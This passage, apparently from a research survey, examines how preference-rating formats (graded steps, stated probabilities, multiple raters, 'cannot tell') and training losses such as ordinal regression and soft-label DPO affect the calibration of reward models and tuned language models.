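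The prompt makes a large difference for some models. When Tao and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 difficult factual questions with an ordinary prompt, the confidence of its wording had an AUROC of 0.62. Telling it to hedge when uncertain raised AUROC to 0.82 and lowered ECE from 0.54 to 0.20. For GPT-5, the same instruction raised AUROC only from 0.50 to 0.53. Refusals were counted as zero confidence in the AUROC figures, so some of Claude's improvement may have come from declining more questions. Zhang and colleagues found that adding praise or criticism to the prompt raised stated confidence without bringing it closer to token probability.

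Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked both base and tuned models to state their confidence as a percentage and as a phrase from a list running from "very low" to "very high". Their design would work equally well for counting how many levels of confidence the models use.

Supervised examples can narrow the range of confidence a model states. Cacioli fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence based on how many of ten sampled answers to a question were right. The first attempt used only questions whose most common answer was correct, so nearly all the training examples had high confidence. The model continued to state near-maximum confidence for almost every question, and its AUROC fell to 0.51.

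Cacioli then included the other questions. The model had been right all ten times or wrong all ten times on 85% of them, so most of the targets were 95% or 5%. After training, the model stated 95% on 498 of 1,000 new questions and 5% on 494. AUROC rose to 0.77, so two levels were much more informative than the single level the model had used before. But the model was right 77% of the time when it stated 95%, and 22% of the time when it stated 5%. Training on coarse targets made the model express coarse confidence, but the targets were based on whether answers were correct, not on which response a rater preferred.

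Leng and colleagues' finding is still the most relevant to preference training: preference-trained models used a narrower range of ratings than models with only supervised fine-tuning. Most other studies treat tuning as a single step, without separating preference training from supervised fine-tuning. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) compares base and tuned versions in three model families and reports that tuning raised confidence without a matching gain in accuracy. Tuning didn't consistently increase or decrease the variety of words in the models' explanations, so the rise in confidence doesn't seem to be part of a general loss of variety.

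Even if models clearly used fewer levels of confidence after preference training, that would not show that coarse labels were the cause. A small $\beta$ can reduce a model to two levels of wording even when the labels are accurate, as in the earlier example with confident and hedged answers. Moving every rating toward the top of the scale also leaves fewer values to use, whatever the reason for the move.

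Models could have learned to round their confidence to figures like 90% and 95%, as people do, without any preference training, because pretraining text and supervised examples contain plenty of people's rounded numbers. A preference label records which response won and contains no percentage for a model to copy. Preference training could favour "95%" over "87%" only if raters or a reward model compared responses that stated such figures, and Leng and colleagues note that preference datasets rarely include them.

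## Which rating formats keep degrees of uncertainty?

Developers who want to record a 60% preference as 60% can add steps to the scale, ask for a separate confidence rating or a probability, collect choices from several raters, define each step as a percentage of people, or let raters say they can't tell. These formats capture different kinds of doubt. The best tests of them come from image and text classification, where raters decide what something is rather than which response is better, so these tests are only indirect evidence about preference labels.

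### One pair, five raters, three formats

Suppose five raters compare the plain and hedged responses about Euclid, and privately put the chance that the plain one is better at 40%, 55%, 60%, 65% and 70%. To turn their answers into one soft label, a developer can take the average, as *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) describes:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} l_i$$

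Here $M$ is the number of raters, and $l_i$ is 1 if rater $i$ chose the plain response and 0 if she chose the hedged one. The average also works for graded answers, where $l_i$ can be any value from 0 to 1.

| Format | The five answers | Soft label | Matching reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one response | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 80% | 1.39 |
| Nearest of five steps (0, 25, 50, 75, 100%) | 50, 50, 50, 75, 75% | 60% | 0.41 |
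| Give a probability | 40, 55, 60, 65, 70% | 58% | 0.32 |

Single choices exaggerate the preference because four of the five raters lean slightly the same way. The five-step scale comes close to the raters' average, but partly by luck. If all five had been at 60%, each would have picked the middle step, and the label would have been 50%.

### Disagreement and doubt are not interchangeable

Suppose five other raters give probabilities of 95%, 95%, 95%, 3% and 2%. Their average is also 58%, but each rater is almost certain, and they disagree with one another. If they could only choose a response, three would pick the plain one and the soft label would be 60%. Single choices therefore make this firm but divided group look less sure than the hesitant group, whose label was 80%.

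A standard result in statistics separates the two kinds of uncertainty. If a developer picks a rater at random and she chooses the plain response with her own probability $p_i$, the variance of that choice is

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2$$

The first sum measures doubt within raters, and the second measures disagreement between them. The two sums add up to 0.244 in each group, but doubt accounts for 96% of that total in the hesitant group and 16% in the divided group.

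Hesitant raters and divided raters call for different remedies. The hesitant raters might all become sure if they could look up the date. The divided raters may disagree over whether an answer should be cautious at all, which looking up the date wouldn't settle. A developer who keeps only the average can't tell which group produced it, so the individual answers are worth storing.

A trained model's probabilities have the same ambiguity. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) points out that when a language classifier spreads its probability evenly over the possible answers, this can mean that people find all of them reasonable or that the model doesn't know. Researchers use the same probabilities to represent both. The paper favors using them to represent how people's answers vary, and using other tools to estimate whether the model is wrong.

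The formats compare roughly as follows.

| Format | Uncertainty it captures | Extra cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| More steps | A mixture of the rater's doubt and the size of the difference | Very little | Raters ignore some steps or interpret them differently |
| Separate confidence rating | Doubt within one rater | One more answer per pair | Somebody must decide what number "probably" stands for |
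| Probability or slider | Doubt within one rater, in more detail | More time and effort per pair | Raters overuse 0 and 100, and the last digit may mean little |
| Several raters, one choice each | Disagreement | A full rating for each extra person | It misses doubt that all the raters share |
| Steps defined as percentages of people | Disagreement, as one rater expects it | Clearer instructions | Raters may misjudge what other people think |
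| "Cannot tell" | Whether the rater is in doubt, but not how much | Very little | Raters need different amounts of doubt before they use it |

### Six probabilities or fifty-one choices

*Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (Collins, Bhatt and Weller, 2022) tested whether asking each person for probabilities can replace asking more people. The study used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. An earlier project had asked about 51 people to choose a class for each image and used the vote shares as soft labels. Collins and colleagues point out that if all 51 people were only 51% sure of the same class, they would all vote for it, and the label would record complete certainty.

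In the study, 248 people relabelled 1,000 of the images, most of which were chosen because the earlier raters had disagreed about them. Each person named the most probable class and gave its probability, could do the same for a second class, and ticked any classes the image definitely did not show. About six people labelled each image.

Image classifiers trained on the six raters' probabilities did about as well as those trained on the 51 choices. Their calibration errors were 0.203 and 0.201, compared with 0.277 for classifiers trained on one fixed class per image. Both kinds of label worked better when each training step used one randomly selected rater's label instead of the average. The errors were then 0.184 for the probabilities and 0.194 for the choices, a difference close to the margin of error.

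Asking for probabilities required far fewer raters but more total time. The median probability response took 32 seconds, compared with 1.8 seconds for a single choice. Six raters giving probabilities therefore spent a total of about 192 seconds on each image, compared with about 92 seconds for 51 raters making single choices. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no clear advantage when time is the main constraint.

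A shorter form might change that. The researchers also trained on only the most probable class and its probability, which they estimate would take six people 77 seconds per image. This estimate is rough because it assumes that all five parts of the form take equally long. The calibration error was 0.187, almost as good as with the full form. The exact probabilities may also matter less than the choice of classes. When the researchers ignored the numbers and split the label evenly between the two classes a rater had named, the error was 0.180. But the numbers did seem to help a little in tests against the new raters' own labels.

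Asking each rater for a probability is much more attractive for preference labels on long responses than it was for small photographs, because the question adds proportionally less time. An image takes a second or two to recognize, but a WebGPT comparison took about ten minutes. A 30-second question would lengthen that comparison by 5%, whereas adding a second rater would double the total rating time.

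The choice of format matters most when each pair has only one rater, as in many preference datasets. With one person per image, calibration error against the new raters' labels was 0.38 for probabilities and 0.45 for single choices. The margins of error overlap, but a higher error for single choices makes sense because one person's choice doesn't show how unsure they were.

### How many raters are enough?

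If 60% of people would prefer a response, the share observed among five raters has a standard error of 22 percentage points, compared with 7 points among 50 raters. In *Crowd-Calibrator*, Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024) argue that the three to five labels per item in most language datasets are too few to learn how opinion is distributed. They trained a model to detect hate speech using posts with one to five labels each. Soft labels made the model slightly better calibrated than majority votes did, but it was still often confident about posts that raters disagreed on.

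A model can also average over similar items, so developers have to choose between collecting more labels per item and labeling more items. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) divides a budget of 50,000 preference labels in two ways, with either ten labels for each of 5,000 prompts or one for each of 50,000. The labels came from an AI rater, and the paper used a different training method for each division, so comparing them can't show which is the better way to divide human labeling.

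### What number does "probably" stand for?

In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) studied a much quicker way to record doubt. They used an existing collection of bird photographs in which people had described features such as wing colour and beak shape, and marked each answer "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". The models they tested first identify a bird's features, then use them to choose among 200 species. A person can correct the features, and the model updates its choice.

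The model can use an uncertain correction only after it has been converted to a probability. Collins and colleagues tried several values for "probably" and found that the choice affected how often the model identified the right species, sometimes dramatically, even though people's answers stayed the same. How the researchers distributed the remaining probability also mattered, because somebody who says a beak is "probably" dagger-shaped might be torn between two similar shapes or unsure about all of them. A preference between two responses has only one alternative, so distributing the remainder is largely not a problem, but researchers still have to choose a value for "probably".

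The conversion problem also affects "slightly better" ratings. In *WorldJen* (2026), seven people compared AI-generated videos and marked the winner as "much", "clearly" or "slightly" better. The study treats these as levels of confidence and gives them weights of 3, 2 and 1, though a person can be certain that a video is slightly better. The instructions in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) are more explicit, but they still give "slightly better" two meanings, that the difference is minor or that it is "a matter of personal preference".

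Liu and colleagues' guideline defines "slightly better" in advance to mean that 75% of people would agree. Developers could also measure this percentage by showing other raters a sample of the pairs marked "slightly better" and using the share who agree as the value for that step. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) similarly corrects preference probabilities predicted by a model. It groups similar predictions and replaces them with the share of pairs in the group for which the first response won. For human labels, this approach would measure agreement between people, but not how unsure the original raters were.

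Adding steps to a rating scale doesn't guarantee that raters will use them. During a pilot for *IntelliAsk* (2026), people rated research questions from 1 to 5 for effort, evidence and grounding. After a quarter of the work, the ratings had clustered at 1 and 5. The raters may have been avoiding the middle of the scale, or most of the questions may have been plainly good or bad.

### An explicit "unsure"

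In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) asked 480 people to look at images of digits and answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit from 0 to 9. About six people judged each image. The study didn't ask for numerical estimates of uncertainty because people tend to be poorly calibrated when they give them. Answering separately for each digit was meant to stop people from picking the first plausible one and ignoring the rest.

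Some images were handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. The others were artificial blends of two digits, for which a model supplied probabilities. People's most common answer differed from the original label for about 33% of the blends, compared with 3% of the handwritten digits.

The researchers trained three small networks on different kinds of labels, then measured the KL divergence between each network's probabilities and the distribution of human answers. A lower divergence means a closer match. The table shows the most capable network's results on images that raters disagreed about.

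| Training labels | Handwritten digits | Artificial blends |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 2.21 | 1.61 |
| Majority of the new human answers | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| Soft labels from the same human answers | 0.67 | 0.48 |

The middle row is the main strength of this study because it separates two benefits of relabelling data, correcting mistakes and recording degrees of uncertainty. Earlier comparisons had not separated them. The last two rows have the same most likely digit for each image, so the difference between them comes from recording uncertainty. Soft labels also raised accuracy on these images by 3 to 4 points compared with majority labels.

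Pavlovic and colleagues counted "unsure" as half a "yes" in the labels shown in the table. Counting it as a full "yes" gave almost the same results (0.66 and 0.47). The number assigned to a word mattered much less here than in the bird experiment. One likely reason is that the digit networks learned from an average of six people, whereas each bird correction went directly into a model's decision.

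A low KL divergence shows that a network's uncertainty is close to people's, but not that it predicts the network's own errors. The poor results for the artificial labels also come from only one way of generating them. They are still a reason for caution about replacing raters' probabilities with a model's estimates, since the model may be uncertain about different cases than the raters are.

For preference pairs, the effect of "cannot tell" depends on how developers handle it. Suppose the five hesitant raters choose it whenever they are within ten points of 50%, so that three say they can't tell and two choose the plain response. Dropping the three gives a soft label of 100%, while counting each of them as half a vote for the plain response gives 70%. Developers would also benefit from offering "equally good" as a separate answer, so that nobody mistakes a tie for ignorance. A "cannot tell"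 option can also change the other answers. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding "I don't know" dramatically shifted the distribution of responses.

### Can developers trust raters' confidence?

People are often overconfident even when asked for a probability. In a second part of the bird study, 89 people each described 28 features of two birds by dragging bars to show how probable each option was. They overestimated high probabilities and underestimated low ones, and their most common answers were 0 and 100. Most had a low expected calibration error (ECE), but largely because they correctly gave zero to rare options such as purple.

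Collins and colleagues reply that predictable errors can be corrected, and that forcing unsure people to sound certain may be worse. A calculation with the Brier score supports this. If the true figure is 60% and an overconfident rater says 80%, the extra penalty is $0.2^2 = 0.04$. If the form allows only a choice and the developer records it as 100%, the most overconfident answer possible, the extra penalty is $0.4^2 = 0.16$.

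Raters also use scales differently, so one person's 80% may be more reliable than another's. *Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) tries to correct for this using how often raters agree. With two options, the method takes how often a rater picks an option when a colleague also picks it, divides that by how often she picks it when no colleague does, and multiplies her stated odds by this ratio. If she is 80% sure, or 4 to 1, and the two rates are 60% and 30%, the ratio is 2, so her odds become 8 to 1, or 89%. If her choices were unrelated to her colleagues', the ratio would be 1 and her confidence would stay at 80%, so the method can leave an unreliable rater's confidence too high.

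They tested it on tweets sorted by attitude to COVID-19 vaccines and on fact-checks sorted by topic. Raters had given a confidence score with each label, and some tweets also had a second-choice label. The table shows the ECE of classifiers trained on each kind of label.

| Training labels | Vaccine tweets | Fact-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.237 | 0.211 |
| Soft labels without stated confidence | 0.188 | 0.160 |
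| Soft labels with stated confidence | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| The same, corrected by agreement | 0.099 | 0.118 |

Stated confidence helped much more than the correction, which slightly improved calibration on the tweets and made it worse on the fact-checks. Wu and colleagues think the fact-checks had too many topics and confidence levels, and too little overlap between raters, for reliable estimates. The correction can't work on a preference dataset with one rater per pair unless developers collect a second rating for some pairs.

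Softening labels in any way may also account for some of the gain. Moving a fixed share of probability away from the chosen topic gave an ECE of 0.096 on the fact-checks, the same as using people's own confidence, although it did worse on the tweets (0.167). The test texts were mostly ones on which confident raters had agreed, so the results don't show how the classifiers handled doubtful texts. Like the researchers in the bird study, Wu and colleagues had to convert confidence scores into probabilities. They tried several conversions and kept the one that gave the best classification results.

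Another objection is that detailed questions tire people out. In *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, Mortágua (2025) found fewer labelling errors when a system took raters' mood and fatigue into account. But the raters were simulated, and Mortágua assumed that fatigue makes them perform worse, so the results can't show how much real people tire. The best way to limit fatigue is probably to ask for probabilities on only some pairs. Collins and colleagues suggest looking for the items where a detailed answer would help most.

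False precision is easier to deal with. When the same person in PluriHarms scored two equivalent prompts for harm, the scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases, so a one-point difference can hardly mean much. A developer can offer steps of ten points instead, and the earlier calculation showed that a calibrated forecaster loses almost nothing by rounding to the nearest ten.

The rating format can even change which option people favor. Ghafouri and colleagues cite experiments in which people chose A over B directly but gave B the higher numerical rating. Developers should therefore ask raters for the choice and its probability together, instead of having them score each response separately and then subtracting the scores.

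### Trials on preference pairs

Comparisons of model responses provide much less evidence. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people made 75 comparisons on a five-step scale and repeated them in a later session. They preferred the same response again 74% of the time when they had first marked it "much better", and 59% of the time when they had marked it "slightly better". By the earlier formula for repeated choices, a steady preference of about 71% would produce 59% agreement. The true preference may be stronger, since some people may have moved to "about the same" instead of switching sides. With only 29 slight preferences and 46 strong ones, the difference between the groups could also be due to chance. The researchers kept only the "much better" pairs for testing, again discarding the slight preferences.

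Doubt can also come from the prompt, for example when the request is unclear. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, tried to estimate how much the prompt contributes in Nvidia's HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 datasets, which record the strength of each preference. Most prompts there have only one pair of responses, which isn't enough to tell whether a judgement was doubtful because of the prompt or because the responses were close in quality. The researchers therefore pooled information across prompts, but warn that the estimate may also reflect errors by the models they used to make it.

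*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of three ways to measure preference strength. It trained reward models on MultiPref, in which four raters judged each pair and said whether their preference was slight or clear. The method teaches the reward model to score two responses further apart when the preference between them is stronger. Using agreement among the four raters raised accuracy on a separate benchmark by 3.0 points over an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Using stated strength raised it by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant, and using response time did not help.

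With agreement as the signal, the model reached the ordinary model's final accuracy using about 30% fewer pairs, but each pair needs four ratings. Stated strength may have scored low partly because it has only two levels, which leaves few pairs that can be ranked against each other. Kaufmann and colleagues measured how often the models picked the better response, so the trial doesn't show which signal would give the most realistic reward gaps.

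Recording response time requires no extra question, which made it seem promising. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) draws on psychological research showing that people usually decide faster when their preference is strong. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) argues that developers should start recording it, since this takes little effort and standard datasets don't include it. But a rater comparing two long responses spends most of her time reading, and some people read faster than others. Kaufmann and colleagues accounted for both by comparing times only within each rater and among texts of similar length, but response time still didn't help. They suspect that MultiPref's extra questions about reasons and categories obscured the signal, so a simpler form might give better results. Speed also can't distinguish a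 strong preference from carelessness, and a rater may choose a response quickly because it sounds confident.

Developers could also pay raters for honest probabilities. A proper scoring rule rewards these once the right answer is known, but no later event reveals which of two responses was better. Peer prediction, which *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes, avoids this problem by scoring each rater's reports against those of other raters. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists peer prediction among the methods that could improve feedback for RLHF.

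In a simple version, a rater would state the chance that another randomly chosen rater prefers the plain response, and her bonus would depend on the Brier score of that estimate against the other rater's choice. She would earn the most on average by reporting her real estimate. This scheme would fit well with Liu and colleagues' percentage steps, and it needs a second rater on only a sample of pairs. It works only if raters care about their average score, which they may not if, for example, only the top tenth receive a bonus. There seem to be no published field trials of such payments on preference pairs.

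Paying people to predict one another's answers could also worsen a bias toward confident responses. Suppose a rater knows that the date in the plain response is wrong but expects its tone to persuade most people. She would earn the most by honestly predicting that the plain response will probably win.

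## How can training make use of graded labels?

Suppose a rater marks the plain response about Euclid "slightly better" than the hedged one. A developer can use that grade in training in several ways. Two of the best-known methods change how strongly training widens the gap between the two responses' rewards, but don't limit the gap. Others set a target gap for a slight preference, and training stops widening the gap once it reaches the target. Researchers have mostly judged these methods by how well reward models rank responses, or by how often a judge prefers the tuned model's output. Hardly any of this work shows how graded labels affect a tuned model's confidence.

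### One label, five losses

Afsharrad and colleagues compare the main options. In the table, $s$ is the reward gap in favour of the response the rater preferred, and the target is the gap that minimizes the loss on a single pair.

| Loss | Formula | Target gap for "slightly better" | Target gap for "significantly better" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | $-\log \sigma(s)$ | No limit | No limit |
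| Margin (Llama 2) | $-\log \sigma(s - m)$, with $m$ = 1 or 3 | No limit | No limit |
| Weighted (HelpSteer2) | $-w \log \sigma(s)$, with $w$ = 1 or 3 | No limit | No limit |
| Soft label | $-p \log \sigma(s) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-s)$, with $p$ = 0.75 or 0.95 | 1.10 | 2.94 |
| Ordinal regression | $-\log[\sigma(b - s) - \sigma(a - s)]$, with learned thresholds $a$ and $b$ | Halfway between $a$ and $b$ | No limit |

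Llama 2's margins were 3, 2, 1 and 0, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better". The margins are there so that a stronger preference needs a wider gap between the two responses' reward scores to reach the same loss. But no label has less effect than an ordinary win. "Negligibly better" has the same effect, and "slightly better" pushes the scores further apart. At a gap of 1.10, the margin makes the push from a "slightly better" label about twice as strong.

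HelpSteer2 gives the loss for a slight preference a third of the weight it gives a strong one. This matters if training is short. But multiplying a loss by a constant doesn't change where its minimum is, so with enough training the gap between the two responses' scores can still grow without limit, even for a slight preference.

With a soft label of 0.75, the loss is smallest when $\sigma(s) = 0.75$, which gives a finite gap of $s = \ln 3$, or about 1.10. If the gap grows beyond that, training narrows it again. Soft labels are therefore most useful when raters share the same doubt, because unanimous two-way labels would then set no limit on the gap. A gap of 1.10 is still too wide if the raters were only 60% sure, but the error is limited.

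Soft labels can also count the same doubt twice. Suppose 75% of people prefer the plain response, 25% prefer the hedged one, and they all mark their favourite "slightly better", which counts as a label of 0.75. The average label for the plain response is then $0.75 \times 0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.25 = 0.625$, and the gap is 0.51 instead of 1.10. Liu and colleagues propose that raters use "slightly better" to mean that 75% of people would agree. This would avoid the double counting, because all raters would then give the plain response a label of 0.75.

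### When slight and strong preferences conflict

The training losses differ even more when some labels slightly favour one response and others strongly favour its rival. The earlier rater considered a confident error four times as bad as an unnecessary hedge. The confident wording won seven of her ten comparisons, although the hedged wording was better overall. Suppose she can now mark the confident wording "slightly better" in those seven and "significantly worse" in the other three. The reward model still can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, so it learns the same reward gap between the two wordings for all ten.

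| Loss | Learned gap in favour of the confident wording |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 0.85 |
| Margin | 1.31 |
| Weighted | −0.25 |
| Soft label | 0.16 |
| Ordinal regression, with thresholds at 0.5, 1.5 and 3 | 0.08 |

Only the weighted loss favors the hedged wording, because it counts each strong preference as three votes, for a total of nine to seven. The resulting gap reflects how much the choice matters, but it no longer estimates how often people would choose each wording.

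The margin loss makes the problem worse. Each label's push on the gap has a fixed maximum, and at a gap of 0.85 the three strong labels are already at 70% of it. A margin of 3 increases their push by only about 40%, while a margin of 1 increases the push of the seven slight labels by about 80%. So a developer who adds margins to make strong preferences count for more can end up strengthening the slight ones more.

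### Learning the steps from the data

The margins, weights and soft labels above are numbers that somebody chose. Ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories, estimates the boundaries between categories from the labels themselves. Afsharrad and colleagues adapted it to reward models. Each category covers a range of reward gaps, and the probability of a label such as "slightly better" is

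$$P(\text{slightly better}) = \sigma(b - s) - \sigma(a - s)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the lower and upper thresholds of its range. With thresholds at 0.5 and 1.5, the best gap for that label is 1. Even at that gap, the model expects only 24% of raters to say "slightly better". It expects 38% to express a stronger preference for the same response, 20% to call a tie and 18% to prefer the other response. With a single threshold on each side of zero, this becomes Rao and Kupper's model of ties.

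The method fixes the reward gap for "slightly better" relative to the gaps for other labels, but the gap's absolute size depends partly on how strongly training penalizes large thresholds. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if the model already places every training pair in the right range, multiplying all the scores and thresholds by the same number above 1 lowers the loss further. Without a correction, the thresholds and reward gaps grew together throughout training. A penalty on large thresholds stopped this growth.

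The researchers trained reward models from three language models on the seven-step labels in HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and tested them on two benchmarks. The main version of ordinal regression had the highest average accuracy in seven of the 12 comparisons, and one of the older losses did in four. The advantage is modest, and each result comes from a single random seed.

Predicting the strength of a preference is a more direct test. On HelpSteer3's validation data, the model predicted the exact step about 55% of the time and came within one step about 85% of the time. The second measure is lenient because a predicted tie is within one step of a slight preference in either direction. On HelpSteer2's test set, the model was exactly right 30% of the time and within one step 72.5% of the time. When the researchers trained models with the older losses and fitted thresholds afterwards, the best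 model came within one step only 49% of the time. This suggests that strength information is hard to recover later if training hasn't built it into the scores.

The model usually did better when Afsharrad and colleagues forced the learned thresholds to be the same distance from zero on both sides, which suggests that raters mean about the same thing by "slightly better" whether they prefer the first response or the second. The thresholds nearest zero settled first in training, while the outer ones kept moving for longer, sometimes in sudden jumps. The researchers take this as a sign that the model learns to separate moderate preferences before extreme ones. But all raters share one set of thresholds, so the method can't show whether some raters use "slightly" for a preference that others would call "much".

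Ordinal regression also made large mistakes rarer. On RewardBench, an ordinary Bradley–Terry model ranked 433 pairs wrongly, with an average score gap of 3.83. The ordinal model ranked 282 wrongly, with an average gap of 0.50. Read as log odds, those gaps correspond to 98% and 62% confidence in the wrong response. Afsharrad and colleagues interpret the difference as better calibration, but the penalty on thresholds also keeps all the scores small. To separate the two effects, they would need to compare the gaps on correctly ranked pairs as well, or report a calibration error.

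In another test, Afsharrad and colleagues moved every training label one step up or down at random, which turns about half of the slight preferences into ties. Average accuracy on RewardBench stayed between 0.81 and 0.85, compared with 0.84 for the original labels. Such a small difference suggests that ranking accuracy is a poor test of whether a model has learned fine gradations. The study covers only reward models. It includes a version for DPO but leaves testing it to future work, so it doesn't show how a tuned model's confidence would change.

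### Soft labels in DPO

DPO can use a soft label directly, by replacing $s$ in the soft-label loss with the difference between DPO's own scores for the two responses. Researchers call this conservative DPO. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* proposes an alternative, geometric DPO, which shrinks the difference in scores before applying the ordinary loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big((2p - 1)\,s\big)$$

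The method replaces each response's probability with a weighted geometric average of the two responses' probabilities, which gives it its name. A label of 0.95 leaves 90% of the difference in log-probability between the two responses, a label of 0.75 leaves half, and a label of 0.5 leaves none, so tied pairs have no effect on training.

At the start of training, when $s$ is 0, conservative and geometric DPO push equally hard on any given pair. Later, with a label of 0.75, conservative DPO stops pushing when $s$ reaches 1.10, while geometric DPO continues, though more weakly. Like the weighted loss, geometric DPO learns more slowly from slight preferences but sets no target for them.

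The researchers tested the methods on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, with soft labels from a larger version. For most pairs in existing preference datasets, the larger model gave one response at least a 95% chance of being better, so the researchers created new pairs whose responses were closer in quality. The larger model also judged the results, and the table shows how often it preferred the tuned model's response to one from GPT-4.

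| Task | DPO with two-way labels | Conservative DPO | Geometric DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 4.0% | 3.8% | 4.7% |
| Helpful replies | 16.2% | 16.1% | 19.8% |
| Harmless replies | 41.0% | 39.5% | 43.3% |
| Plans for everyday activities | 66.2% | 35.7% | 72.4% |

Conservative DPO did slightly worse than ordinary DPO on three tasks and much worse on the fourth. On the planning task, it was the best of the three losses at predicting which response the larger model would prefer, even though it produced the least preferred text. Ordinary DPO predicted 94% of these preferences correctly on familiar kinds of pairs, but only 62% and 66% when the pairs included responses from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

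The researchers illustrate their explanation with a simulation of 100 possible actions, whose rewards rise steadily from the first to the last. Most of the training examples come from two clusters, one of them in the low-reward region. A model trained with the conservative loss fits the preferences accurately and moves only a moderate distance from the training examples, so its most probable action stays in the low-reward cluster. The other two losses move it further, into the high-reward region. In the text experiments, the models always produced their most probable continuation, so the results depended on which response a model ranked first, not on whether its probabilities were accurate.

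Graded labels may not make models less extreme if developers choose a loss by its win rate, because they will tend to choose one that sets no limit on how strongly the model can favor a slightly preferred response. Conservative DPO has a finite target, but that target can still be extreme when $\beta$ is small. With a label of 0.75 and $\beta = 0.1$, the target multiplies the odds of the preferred response by $3^{10}$, or 59,049. With $\beta = 1$, it multiplies them by 3.

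Geometric DPO widened the reward gap less than ordinary DPO did during training. The researchers measured win rates and how well the models predicted preferences, but they did not test whether the tuned models hedged more or whether their confidence in factual answers was more accurate.

### Reward models that predict a range

All the methods so far give each response a single score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, have the reward model predict a range of possible scores instead. One version predicts an average $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\tau$ for each response, and the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

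$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\tau_A^2 + \tau_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a bell curve below a value. If A's average is one point higher and both standard deviations are 0.5, 92% of raters should choose A. If both are 2, only 64% should. The model can therefore represent a large average difference that people disagree about, which a single reward gap can't do. Another version divides the scale into evenly spaced scores and predicts a probability for each. Both learn from ordinary two-way labels.

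The spread represents what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context, which is anything that affects a rater's judgement but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or which instructions she followed. They prove that an ordinary reward model ranks responses by how often they would win against the alternatives, whatever the hidden context. In their example, most customers of a college admissions chatbot have high incomes and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students. Responses that mention the grant therefore lose most comparisons, even though the information is extremely valuable to the minority who need it.

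Whether an answer is true can also be hidden context, if the rater can look it up and the reward model can't. A reward model that predicts a range of values could then give the confident wording a wider range than the hedged wording, because the value of the confident wording depends more on whether the answer is right. A developer could reward the low end of each range instead of the average, which would favour hedging when the confident wording is risky.

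Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this kind of caution on harmful requests instead of factual ones. They trained the reward model on Anthropic's preference data, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without labels showing which criterion each rater had used. They then measured the share of variation in predicted scores that the response text explained. For the version that predicts an average and a standard deviation, the share was 89% on the helpfulness data alone and 77% on the harmlessness data alone. It fell to 53% on the two combined, which showed that the model had detected the conflict between the criteria without the labels.

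They also gave the reward models pairs of responses to prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response 25% of the time. The version with evenly spaced scores preferred it 32% of the time when responses were judged by their average predicted score, but 13% when they were judged by the bottom 1% of their predicted range. Predicting the spread therefore helped only when it was used cautiously. They did not report calibration error or tune a chatbot with these rewards, so the effect on a chatbot's confidence remained untested.

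*PEBS* (2026) models the differences between raters more directly. It notes that a reward model trained on pooled labels fits an average rater who may not resemble any actual one, so it adjusts the scores separately for each rater. For raters with little data, it keeps the adjustments close to the average.

Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, grouped labels by the values behind them and divided the reward gap by a different temperature for each group. They measured calibration by plotting how often people preferred a response against the predicted probability, where a slope of 1 is ideal and a slope below 1 means overconfidence. On Anthropic's data, their method had an average slope of 1.00 across groups, compared with 1.13 for a model trained on majority labels. The majority-label model was slightly underconfident on average, so coarse labels don't always make a reward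 model overconfident. Both methods used two-way labels, so the improvement came from knowing more about each judgement rather than from recording it on a finer scale. The measurements again cover only the reward model's predictions.

### AI judges that state a probability

Developers increasingly use language models as judges to supply preference labels, but a judge that always picks a winner loses gradation just as a two-way form does. *Evaluating Human-LLM Alignment on Visualization Preference* (2026) compared recent models with a panel of people on 24 pairs of charts. When people disagreed about a pair, the models tended to give nearly the same verdict every time. Their verdicts were roughly four times as far from the panel's votes as a perfectly calibrated judge's would be. Only Phi-4 matched the calibrated judge, which the researchers attribute to unstable answers rather than good judgement.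 The study used too few pairs to rank the models against one another.

*Judging with Confidence* trains judges to state the probability that the second response is better. One method fine-tunes the judge on vote shares, such as 7 out of 10. The other uses reinforcement learning with a single two-way vote per pair, and rewards a stated probability $p$ by

$$R = 1 - (p - y)^2$$

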